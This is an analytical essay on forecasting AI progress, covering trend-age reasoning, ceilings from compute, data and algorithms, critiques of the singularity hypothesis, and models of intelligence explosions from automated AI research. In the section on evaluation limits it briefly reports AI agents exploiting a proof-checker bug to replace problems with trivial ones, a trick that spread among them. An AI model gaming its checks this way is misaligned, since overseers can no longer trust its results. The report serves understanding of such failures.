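But the earlier curves only describe methods that people had already invented, so we can't use them to predict whether anyone will find the next one, how much it will cost or whether anyone will pay for it. In 1976 the history of airspeed looked like a succession of engines with another one due. Progress in accelerators had a similar interruption in 1993, when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider during construction. The Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008 with a much lower design energy than the Super Collider, is still the most powerful accelerator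 in the world.

Hindsight also makes the replacement of one method by the next look more reliable than it was. People draw the long exponential through the methods that worked, while a field in which no second method was found looks like an ordinary S-curve and rarely appears on such charts. The history of successive methods is therefore good evidence against the claim that a trend must end when its current method does, but it doesn't justify assuming that the trend will continue.

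### What a trend's age can tell us

When the cause of a trend is unknown, Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, under which the trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He explains the reasoning with geysers in his May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten.

Suppose a visitor reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago. If they know nothing else about it, they should think an eruption in the next hour extremely unlikely, since they would have to have arrived in the last hour of a cycle lasting more than 100,000 years. If the last eruption was instead ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

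The formula follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years and will last L years in total, the fraction of its life already over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if that fraction is at most T/(T + t), so the probability that it will is T/(T + t).

For the second geyser, the chance that an hour passes without an eruption is 10/70, so the chance of seeing one is 86%. For AI, T is seven years, so the formula gives Alexander's 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that the trend ends within two years.

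The median is seven more years, since the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least that long. Alexander calls it the median in one place, but elsewhere says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". The mean is infinite under this formula, because a few trends last an extremely long time. It equals the area under T/(T + t), and that area grows without limit as t increases. Even if we count at most 100 more years for any trend, the mean is about 19 years.

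Alexander's 22% depends on whether seven more years is the median or the mean. A more general version of the formula is (T/(T + t))^α, where a larger α makes long survival less likely. The 22% requires α to be 1. For seven more years to be the mean, α would have to be 2. The chance of an end within two years would then be 40%, and the median would be 2.9 years.

#### Trying the rule on the past

The rule would have done very badly on world population. By 1960 the hyperbolic pattern had lasted nearly 2,000 years, so the rule would have given about a 0.5% chance that it would break within a decade, but the growth rate peaked within that decade.

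The rule would have done better on fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the shared component of countries' fertility rates peaked in 1978. By 2015 the decline had lasted 37 years, so the rule would have given it a 79% chance of lasting another ten, and it did. The rule also applies to trends that have stopped. The airspeed record has stood for fifty years, which implies a 17% chance that someone will break it in the next ten.

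None of these results can confirm or refute the rule, because the rule is about frequencies. Testing it would require sampling many trends at random moments and checking whether about 22% of them ended before their age increased by two-sevenths. These three cases are not a random sample because they were already well known, and the population forecast is especially unrepresentative because it became famous for failing.

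#### Start dates

Small changes in the start date make little difference. Alexander suggests 2017 as an alternative, which he gives as the year of GPT-1, though OpenAI released that model in 2018. Starting in 2017 would lower the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 18%.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as the same trend. Alexander writes that the expected time until a trend "changes shape" should equal the time since its last change. By that definition, the current trend began with the 2024 speed-up, so the chance of another change within two years is 50% rather than 22%. Someone who instead treats AI as the latest part of a century of progress in computing would get less than 2%.

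The 22% and 50% probabilities cover any change of shape, including a speed-up such as an intelligence explosion. The rule doesn't give separate probabilities for speeding up and slowing down, so neither figure is the chance that AI progress will slow down.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People usually start to analyse a trend once it has become impressive or expensive, which may be late in its course. Von Foerster's team wrote about population growth shortly before it peaked, when it was faster than ever and worried many people. If fast growth both attracts attention and uses up whatever sustains it, the rule will overestimate how much time is left.

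#### Knowing the causes

Alexander says it is better to understand the process behind a trend than to rely on how long the trend has lasted. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it doesn't need the epidemic's age to forecast its course. Similarly, the limit on births was enough to show that hyperbolic population growth could not continue, because it would soon have required an impossible number of them.

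AI is somewhere between these cases and the unmarked geyser. Forecasters know a lot about what data centres cost and how companies build them, but much less about why larger models keep getting better. Alexander says that people who have studied the details think companies can keep scaling up AI at the current rate for another few years. For computing power, which has known costs and suppliers, that estimate should replace the rule. The rule may still be a reasonable starting point for forecasting the supply of new training methods, since nobody has a good model of it.

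Alexander uses the rule to argue that sceptics who say AI will never reach some worrying level should either give a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't start from the trend's age. This is a fair demand, but it applies equally to people who extrapolate. Even with 2019 as the starting date, the rule gives the trend only a 58% chance of lasting another five years, so a confident forecast that depends on five more years of the same growth also needs a causal argument that the growth will continue.

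## Estimating the ceiling from its causes

Early data leave the ceiling of an S-curve almost undetermined, so analysts have to estimate it from what would stop the growth. AI developers could run out of money, electricity, training data or ideas for better algorithms, and the lowest of these limits sets the ceiling.

### How high the ceiling needs to be

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will reach 1,000 times today's level on a ratio scale. Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, that would mean tasks of about eight years of full-time work. On a logistic curve, the time to reach the target is

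t = (D/ln 2) × ln(M(R − 1)/(R − M))

M is the target and R is the ceiling, both as multiples of today's level. D is the doubling time while the ceiling is far away. The formula works only if R is greater than M, since otherwise the curve never reaches the target.

| Ceiling (today = 1) | Time to 1,000, doubling every 4 months | Time to 1,000, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Never | Never |
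| 1,100 | 4.5 years | 13.4 years |
| 2,000 | 3.7 years | 11.0 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 years | 10.0 years |

If the ceiling is high enough for AI to reach 1,000, the date it does so depends mostly on the doubling time. Raising the ceiling from 2,000 to 1,000,000 brings that date forward by only one doubling time. A very rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore good enough if the estimate is far above 1,000, but nearly useless if it is close to 1,000.

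### Where growth could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, and can lose a game that is unfair from the start.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The solar system has one star, and the galaxy has about 200 billion. Reaching the others would take a very long time.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
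- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much worse use of a computer than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on local circumstances, so little of it is available for training.
- **The starting system.** The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop the process before any of the other limits do.

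If one of the lower ceilings stops an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, the final system could be far from perfect. People often assume that an explosion would reach those limits, and then reason about the final system as if it knew everything. Explosions that begin with different systems could also end at different levels.

Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical upper bound on intelligence called AIXI, a mathematically idealized agent that earns the highest possible average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each small improvement. The bound is useful for defining intelligence, but we can't use it to estimate how close a real machine could come.

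### Limits on speed and limits on level

Many obstacles to AI progress would slow it without ever stopping it. Ord separates a ceiling on the level from limits on how quickly the level can rise:

| What has a maximum | Shape of the curve in the long run |
|---|---|
| The level | Flat |
| The slope | Straight line |
| The growth rate | Exponential |

A fixed yearly supply of new chips, for example, would limit the slope of total computing power without causing a plateau.

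Ord thinks a limit on the growth rate is particularly likely, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. If a round can't take less than a month and each one adds 10%, growth can't exceed about 3.1-fold a year, which would still allow a thousandfold rise in about six years.

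### Money, chips and electricity

Of the three factors behind the growth in effective compute, spending most obviously can't keep growing at its current pace. Hardware investment is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If it were 0.5% of the world's economic output today, at that rate it would exceed all of today's output in just under six years. Spending growth has to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

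Electricity would run short about as quickly. If the energy efficiency of chips improves at the same rate as computing power per dollar, electricity use grows in line with spending. After five years, a group of data centres that started out using 1% of the world's electricity would need nearly all of today's supply.

But even if spending stopped growing, effective compute would keep growing as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

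| What is still growing | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 11-fold a year | 3.4 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold a year | 5.5 months |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold a year | 21 months |

The middle row may be too optimistic. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and larger experiments need more computing power, so algorithmic progress could slow when spending slows.

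Adding chips also doesn't always increase useful computing in proportion. As models grow, chips can spend more time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Genewein and colleagues expect this to cause diminishing returns unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware or faster connections. They leave open whether shortages of chips, energy and sites for data centres would cause a plateau of several years or only a slowdown.

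### Training data

Developers are using high-quality text faster than people write it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply will run out later this decade. Images, audio and video may last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough to keep up either.

The obvious substitute is text written by AI systems. Training each model directly on the last one's output can make models worse. It works better to use computing power to have each model search for good answers, then train the next model on the best ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar method, playing against itself, to reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go.

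Simulations and practice tasks also provide data. Genewein and colleagues say that later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on general data, or more. A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It could limit progress much more in fields where nobody can easily tell good output from bad.

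### Better algorithms

The most uncertain number by far is how much more efficient AI software could become. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models AI that improves its own software. It assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (tenfold steps) once AI had automated AI research. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

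The estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* comes partly from interviews in which people guessed how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. One author calls the estimates of these limits "especially speculative" and agrees with a reader that the true uncertainty is much larger than the model's range. According to the paper, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Their doubt is about how long self-improvement would keep accelerating, so it doesn't imply that all progress would end there.

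Effective compute is the product of spending, computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its ceiling is the product of their ceilings. Suppose spending can still rise 30-fold and computing power per dollar 100-fold. The ceiling is then 30,000 times today's level if algorithms can become only 10 times more efficient, and 3 billion times today's level if they can become a million times more efficient. Better estimates of the world's electricity supply would do little to narrow this range.

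### Physical limits of computation

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information (Landauer's principle), a maximum speed of computation (Bremermann's limit), and a maximum amount of information that a region of given size and energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound). These limits are a long way off. On one rough estimate, ordinary computing could become about 100,000 times more energy-efficient. That would take 28 years if efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go much further.

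More computing power also helps very little with some problems. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so a million times more computing power allows only 20 more choices. For the same reason, no realistic computer will play provably perfect chess. But Genewein and colleagues point out that chess programs play extremely well without searching every possibility. Many hard problems have good approximate solutions, and often the only way to learn how good these can be is to find them. We can therefore learn little about how capable AI can become from a proof that a perfect solution is out of reach.

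### Why logarithmic returns aren't a ceiling

AI often improves with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount to a score. A logarithm has no maximum, so this pattern doesn't show that progress is about to stop, though people sometimes read it that way. If resources grow exponentially, the score rises in a straight line.

The ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year while effective compute has grown about 11-fold a year, which is roughly 13 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If this relationship held and spending stopped growing, the index would rise by about 9 points a year. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would rise by about 2 points a year, so progress would slow severely but would not stop. Ord makes a similar point about the standard economic models of research, in which diminishing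 returns alone can never stop progress.

Logarithmic returns do matter when resources have a ceiling of their own. At 13 points for each tenfold increase, a 30,000-fold rise in effective compute would add about 60 ECI points, while a 3-billion-fold rise would add about 125. A 100,000-fold uncertainty about resources therefore becomes roughly a twofold uncertainty about the gain in ECI. Even the smaller gain would be large when measured by METR's time horizon. At 5 ECI points per doubling, 60 points is 12 doublings, or about a 4,000-fold rise. These numbers extrapolate far beyond any data, but they show that returns can diminish and still leave plenty of room for progress.

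### The case for a ceiling far above human ability

Human brains are a poor guide to the limits of intelligence because they evolved under tight constraints. A brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and uses cells that signal far more slowly than transistors. There is no reason to expect the best possible thinking machine to have the same limits.

Digital systems also have advantages that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues list faster thinking, larger working memory, and the ability to move to better hardware. People can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and many copies can share their experience directly. A human expert takes decades to train and can't pass on their skills this way.

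For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. Even if each system were about as capable as a person, millions of them might outperform any human organisation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives an example based on an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A million-fold rise in effective compute might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. Counting only numbers and speed, the research workforce would be 4,000 times larger.

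It isn't clear how much of this would be useful, because identical copies may make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI systems today gain mostly from working in parallel and often specialise only superficially, whereas human organisations also benefit from people with different expertise. AlphaZero is strong evidence that human ability isn't a natural ceiling, but it is weaker evidence about science or politics, because board games have fixed rules and a clear winner.

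### The case for a low or uneven ceiling

In many fields, experiments take more time than thinking. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever the researchers are. AI could design better trials and need fewer of them, and simulations could replace some experiments, but accurate simulation may be impossible for complicated systems such as living organisms and economies.

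Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. The researchers think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on pre-Newton texts could work out general relativity. That is a reasonable guess, though no individual person of that period could have done it either. If the barrier is real, it might keep a single system near human level without preventing large groups of systems from going further.

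Evaluation could also be a limit. Training requires telling better answers from worse ones, which is difficult when people can't judge the answers. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall for this reason, or that systems could learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one case study, AI agents working on mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker that let them replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents.

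These limits affect some fields much more than others, so there may be no single ceiling for AI. Programming ability could rise far above human level while medical research speeds up only modestly. An intelligence explosion depends on the ceiling for the skills that AI research needs. These include programming, where the ceiling looks high, and judging which experiments are worth running, where METR's staff have found models much weaker.

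### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt.

1. Such extreme growth is unlikely in advance, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
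2. Good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s.
3. One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can become at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical constraints. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
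5. Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains.

Thorstad also criticises two well-known arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer builds proportionally more intelligent machines, and offered Alan Turing as an example. Turing wasn't vastly more able than an average person, but he designed a computer and the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described ways AI might become easier to improve, such as training on larger collections of text. Thorstad finds several of these plausible but sees no reason to think they would sustain rapid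 growth for long.

Thorstad's second and third reasons are about speed, so they don't imply a low ceiling. Even if research could never run more than ten times as fast as it does today, it could still make ten times as much progress each year. This doesn't hurt his argument much, since he is arguing against rapid growth, not eventual superintelligence. But it means his case can't support a forecast that AI will level off near human ability.

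Genewein and colleagues partly answer the objection that ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades, while a company with AI researchers could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work. Thorstad anticipates part of this reply, saying that the difficulty is in the problem and remains when AI works on it. That is true, and faster research would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Still, an 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings is only 14% more effort for each doubling. The outcome depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of AI research.

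The evidence for Thorstad's fifth reason depends on the choice of scale, because progress in chess is linear only in Elo ratings. He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had done so. The following year, METR published one based on the length of tasks. Thorstad could fairly object that task length isn't a measure of intelligence, but the same objection applies to chess ratings.

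His demand for strong evidence is reasonable. It rules out confidence in an explosion, but a claim that the ceiling is low also needs evidence, and he doesn't estimate the ceiling.

### Vinding's objections

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the usual argument overestimates how much progress depends on intelligence. He distinguishes an individual's cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals in general, which also requires tools, factories, energy and other people. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, and some groups may have had brains 15–20% larger. The changes since then have mostly been in culture and technology. If intelligence is only one of many bottlenecks, removing that one won't cause an explosion.

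Vinding adds that computers have been superhuman at some mental tasks since about 1950, yet economic growth hasn't exploded. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s, even as software became more important. The fastest supercomputers have fallen behind their 1993–2013 trend, to about a tenth of the performance it implied. Electric motors and power transmission are already around 90% efficient, so they can't get much more efficient. He describes each point as weak evidence and finds them fairly convincing only in combination.

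Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Slower population growth explains much of the economic slowdown. Arithmetic is a small part of research, so machines that are superhuman at it still leave people with most of the work. A machine that could do a researcher's whole job would be a different kind of change, though experiments and factories would still limit its speed.

Other technologies also have much more room to improve than electric motors. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about 4. Crushing rock is about 1% efficient. Vinding accepts that his examples weren't meant to be representative.

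Vinding's strongest point is that making better chips depends on existing machines and materials as well as on knowledge, so cleverer software can't speed it up without limit. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would suddenly take off. It is a weaker objection to a software explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms on existing chips, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow that too.

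Vinding doesn't predict an imminent plateau either. He expects technology to keep improving at roughly the pace of recent decades, and cites an estimate that information processing, if it keeps growing at current rates, would reach its ultimate limits in less than 250 years.

### Plateaus that people choose

AI progress can also level off because people decide to stop it. Some AI companies paused training in 2026 over safety concerns. Flat public results during such a pause aren't evidence of a technical limit, just as the long-standing airspeed record doesn't show that faster aircraft are impossible.

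An analyst can often tell a technical ceiling from a pause in training by looking at the inputs. If companies keep increasing the computing power they use for training and scores stay flat, the scores may be near a ceiling. If companies have stopped training, we should expect flat scores wherever the ceiling is. Scores that return to their old growth rate after a pause are further evidence that the limit wasn't technical.

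If a measure of AI progress doubles every four months, a six-month pause leaves it at about a third of the level it would otherwise have reached. If growth then resumes at the same rate, every later milestone arrives six months late. The delay could be shorter if companies keep buying chips and developing algorithms during the pause, because they could catch up quickly afterwards.

Genewein and colleagues expect that serious accidents or a public backlash could make further scaling politically impossible while it was still technically feasible. Competition between companies and countries encourages further scaling, so a pause by one company may have little effect on the best score across all of them. Other possible restrictions mentioned by Ord include mandatory pauses at particular capability levels, which would turn the curve into a staircase, and a limit on how much capability can rise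 each month. A limit of 10% a month would allow exponential growth with a doubling time of about seven months but prevent the growth rate from rising any further.

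## Modelling the feedback from AI that does AI research

The historical trend in AI progress can't show whether there will be an intelligence explosion, because people did most of the research that produced the trend. If AI takes over that research, the amount of research will depend on how good AI already is, and the old trend may not continue.

Suppose software becomes twice as efficient every year in two different fields. Research effort doubles every two years in the first field and every six months in the second. The two fields look identical on a chart of software efficiency. Then AI takes over all the research in both fields. It runs on a fixed number of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. In the first field, each doubling of efficiency now takes about 30% less time than the one before. In the second, each takes twice as long as the one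 before. An analyst could have predicted this difference only by measuring how much research went into each doubling.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop already exists in chip design, where better computer chips power better design tools. But feedback keeps progress accelerating only if it is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

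### From Jones's equation to the returns exponent

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two constants describe what holds research back:

- **λ (duplicated effort)** is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
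- **β (ideas getting harder to find)** is above 0. If β is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a third.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate in this equation always falls. Jones attributed steady exponential growth to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

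dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^p, where k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β

The power p is the returns exponent. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Then the extra AI labour from better software more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next improvement.

In this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. The table assumes that computing power is fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

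| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold rise | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | Slower than exponential |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |

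Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", since A measures how cheaply AI can do research, not how intelligent it is. He suggests treating the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts numbers into a model of this kind. In their scenario, the amount of hardware stops growing when AI becomes able to do every task in AI research, so further progress has to come from better software.

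Research would speed up a lot at the start, because training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The computers that train a leading model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the thinking time needed would fall. As a rough guess, the doubling time of software efficiency could shorten from about six months to one or two months.

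Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an example that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers, each writing at that rate.

| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
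| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the second, it gets harder more slowly than the workforce grows, and the doubling times add up to no more than eight months, however many doublings there are.

They measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β when research effort grows exponentially. So r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which is also when p is above 1. If nobody duplicates anyone else's work, λ is 1 and p equals 2 − 1/r. Ord uses the letter r for the returns exponent p, so his values of r aren't comparable with Eth and Davidson's.

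Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Even slowing progress could therefore be very disruptive. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Estimating r requires data on software efficiency and research effort. Most of the estimates Forethought collected come from Epoch AI. In its study of image recognition, Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field to represent research effort.

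| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much cruder, because it divides a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

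Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these studies leave out. Improvements after a model's main training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the historical period, and some of the software progress may have depended on that growth.

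If λ is 1, an r of 0.5 means that p is 0 and software improves linearly. An r of 2 means that p is 1.5, and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. The range therefore runs from linear progress to a rapid explosion. The adjustments are mostly based on judgement, and they are larger than the gap between the image-recognition estimate and the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is reasonable, but the data would also support leaning the other way.

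### Several feedback loops at once

Keeping hardware fixed simplifies the model but leaves out other ways for AI to speed up its own progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

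Two feedback loops can therefore produce an explosion together even if neither would alone. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 0.3 for chips. If AI automated only one of these kinds of research, growth would fizzle out. But if fixed shares of one AI workforce do both, and the size of that workforce is software efficiency times computing power, the two values of r add up to 1.1 and growth accelerates.

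In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The formula may stop matching reality before then, since new chips need factories, which take years to build. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a fizzle in the fixed-hardware model rules out an intelligence explosion.

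*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar effect between companies. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and the result works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify each other from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, their effects weaken. If companies share improvements, the industry can be above 1 even when each company alone is below 1.

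Nobody seems to have good measurements of these combined loops yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with economic feedback included, as future work.

### Tasks that AI can't do

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of an AI system might not help for the same reason.

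Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform. A fixed number of people do the remaining tasks.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At an elasticity of 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. The higher the elasticity, the less a shortage matters. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output by more than a factor of

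(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which gives these limits:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6-fold |
| 90% | 370-fold |
| 99% | 130,000-fold |

An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own measure of returns, similar to Eth and Davidson's r, and both must be above 1. AI doesn't have to take over every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly enough.

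Tadepalli estimated capability returns from METR's time horizons and efficiency returns from studies of algorithmic progress.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty. This figure shows how uncertain the answer remains given the data, and using it as a forecast would be a mistake. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so on these estimates AI labour would more often be in short supply than tasks that AI can do.

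The biggest uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Genewein and colleagues cite efficiency gains of 3- to 6-fold a year for training and about 3-fold a year for running open-weight models. The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year, but cheaper hardware and competition between companies explain some of that.

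The capability estimate treats progress on METR's tasks as progress through the tasks of AI research, but METR's tasks require little of the judgement that models have been worst at. If models improve more slowly at the parts of research that need this judgement, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Experiments run on chips, and a million AI researchers with no chips for experiments might achieve very little. Tadepalli's model omits this problem because it includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. In practice, experiments compete with those researchers for the same chips.

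Economists often describe such cases with the formula

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research output, E is the amount of experimentation, L is labour, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between E and L. The formula here gives E and L equal weight. The table shows what happens when AI labour increases a million-fold while E stays the same.

| Elasticity | Increase in research output |
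|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 14-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 250,000-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is below 1, extra labour can raise research output only up to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, which would rule out a software explosion unless the number of experiments could also grow. Above 1, labour can replace experiments almost entirely.

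In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity using data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, labour and computing power were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the largest models, they were complements, with an elasticity below 1. Tadepalli's 2026 figure of 0.61 can't settle the disagreement between the two versions, because it is the elasticity between different research tasks.

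The two versions give different answers because they treat the size of experiments differently. If doubling software efficiency also halves the compute each experiment needs, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, and research output doubles at any elasticity. But if useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, and companies always use all their chips for those runs, the number of experiments can't grow, however efficient the software becomes.

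Eth and Davidson mostly expect experiments to need less computing power over time. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. They add that results from small experiments often carry over to large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI systems doing the research could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a model, need little computing power to test.

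They also give a strong argument against their own position. As computing power grew, researchers kept reaching unexplored scales, where the first improvements were easy to find. If hardware stayed fixed, there would be no new scales to explore, and ideas could get harder to find much faster than in the past. They call the question open and suggest studying whether advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depended on growing hardware.

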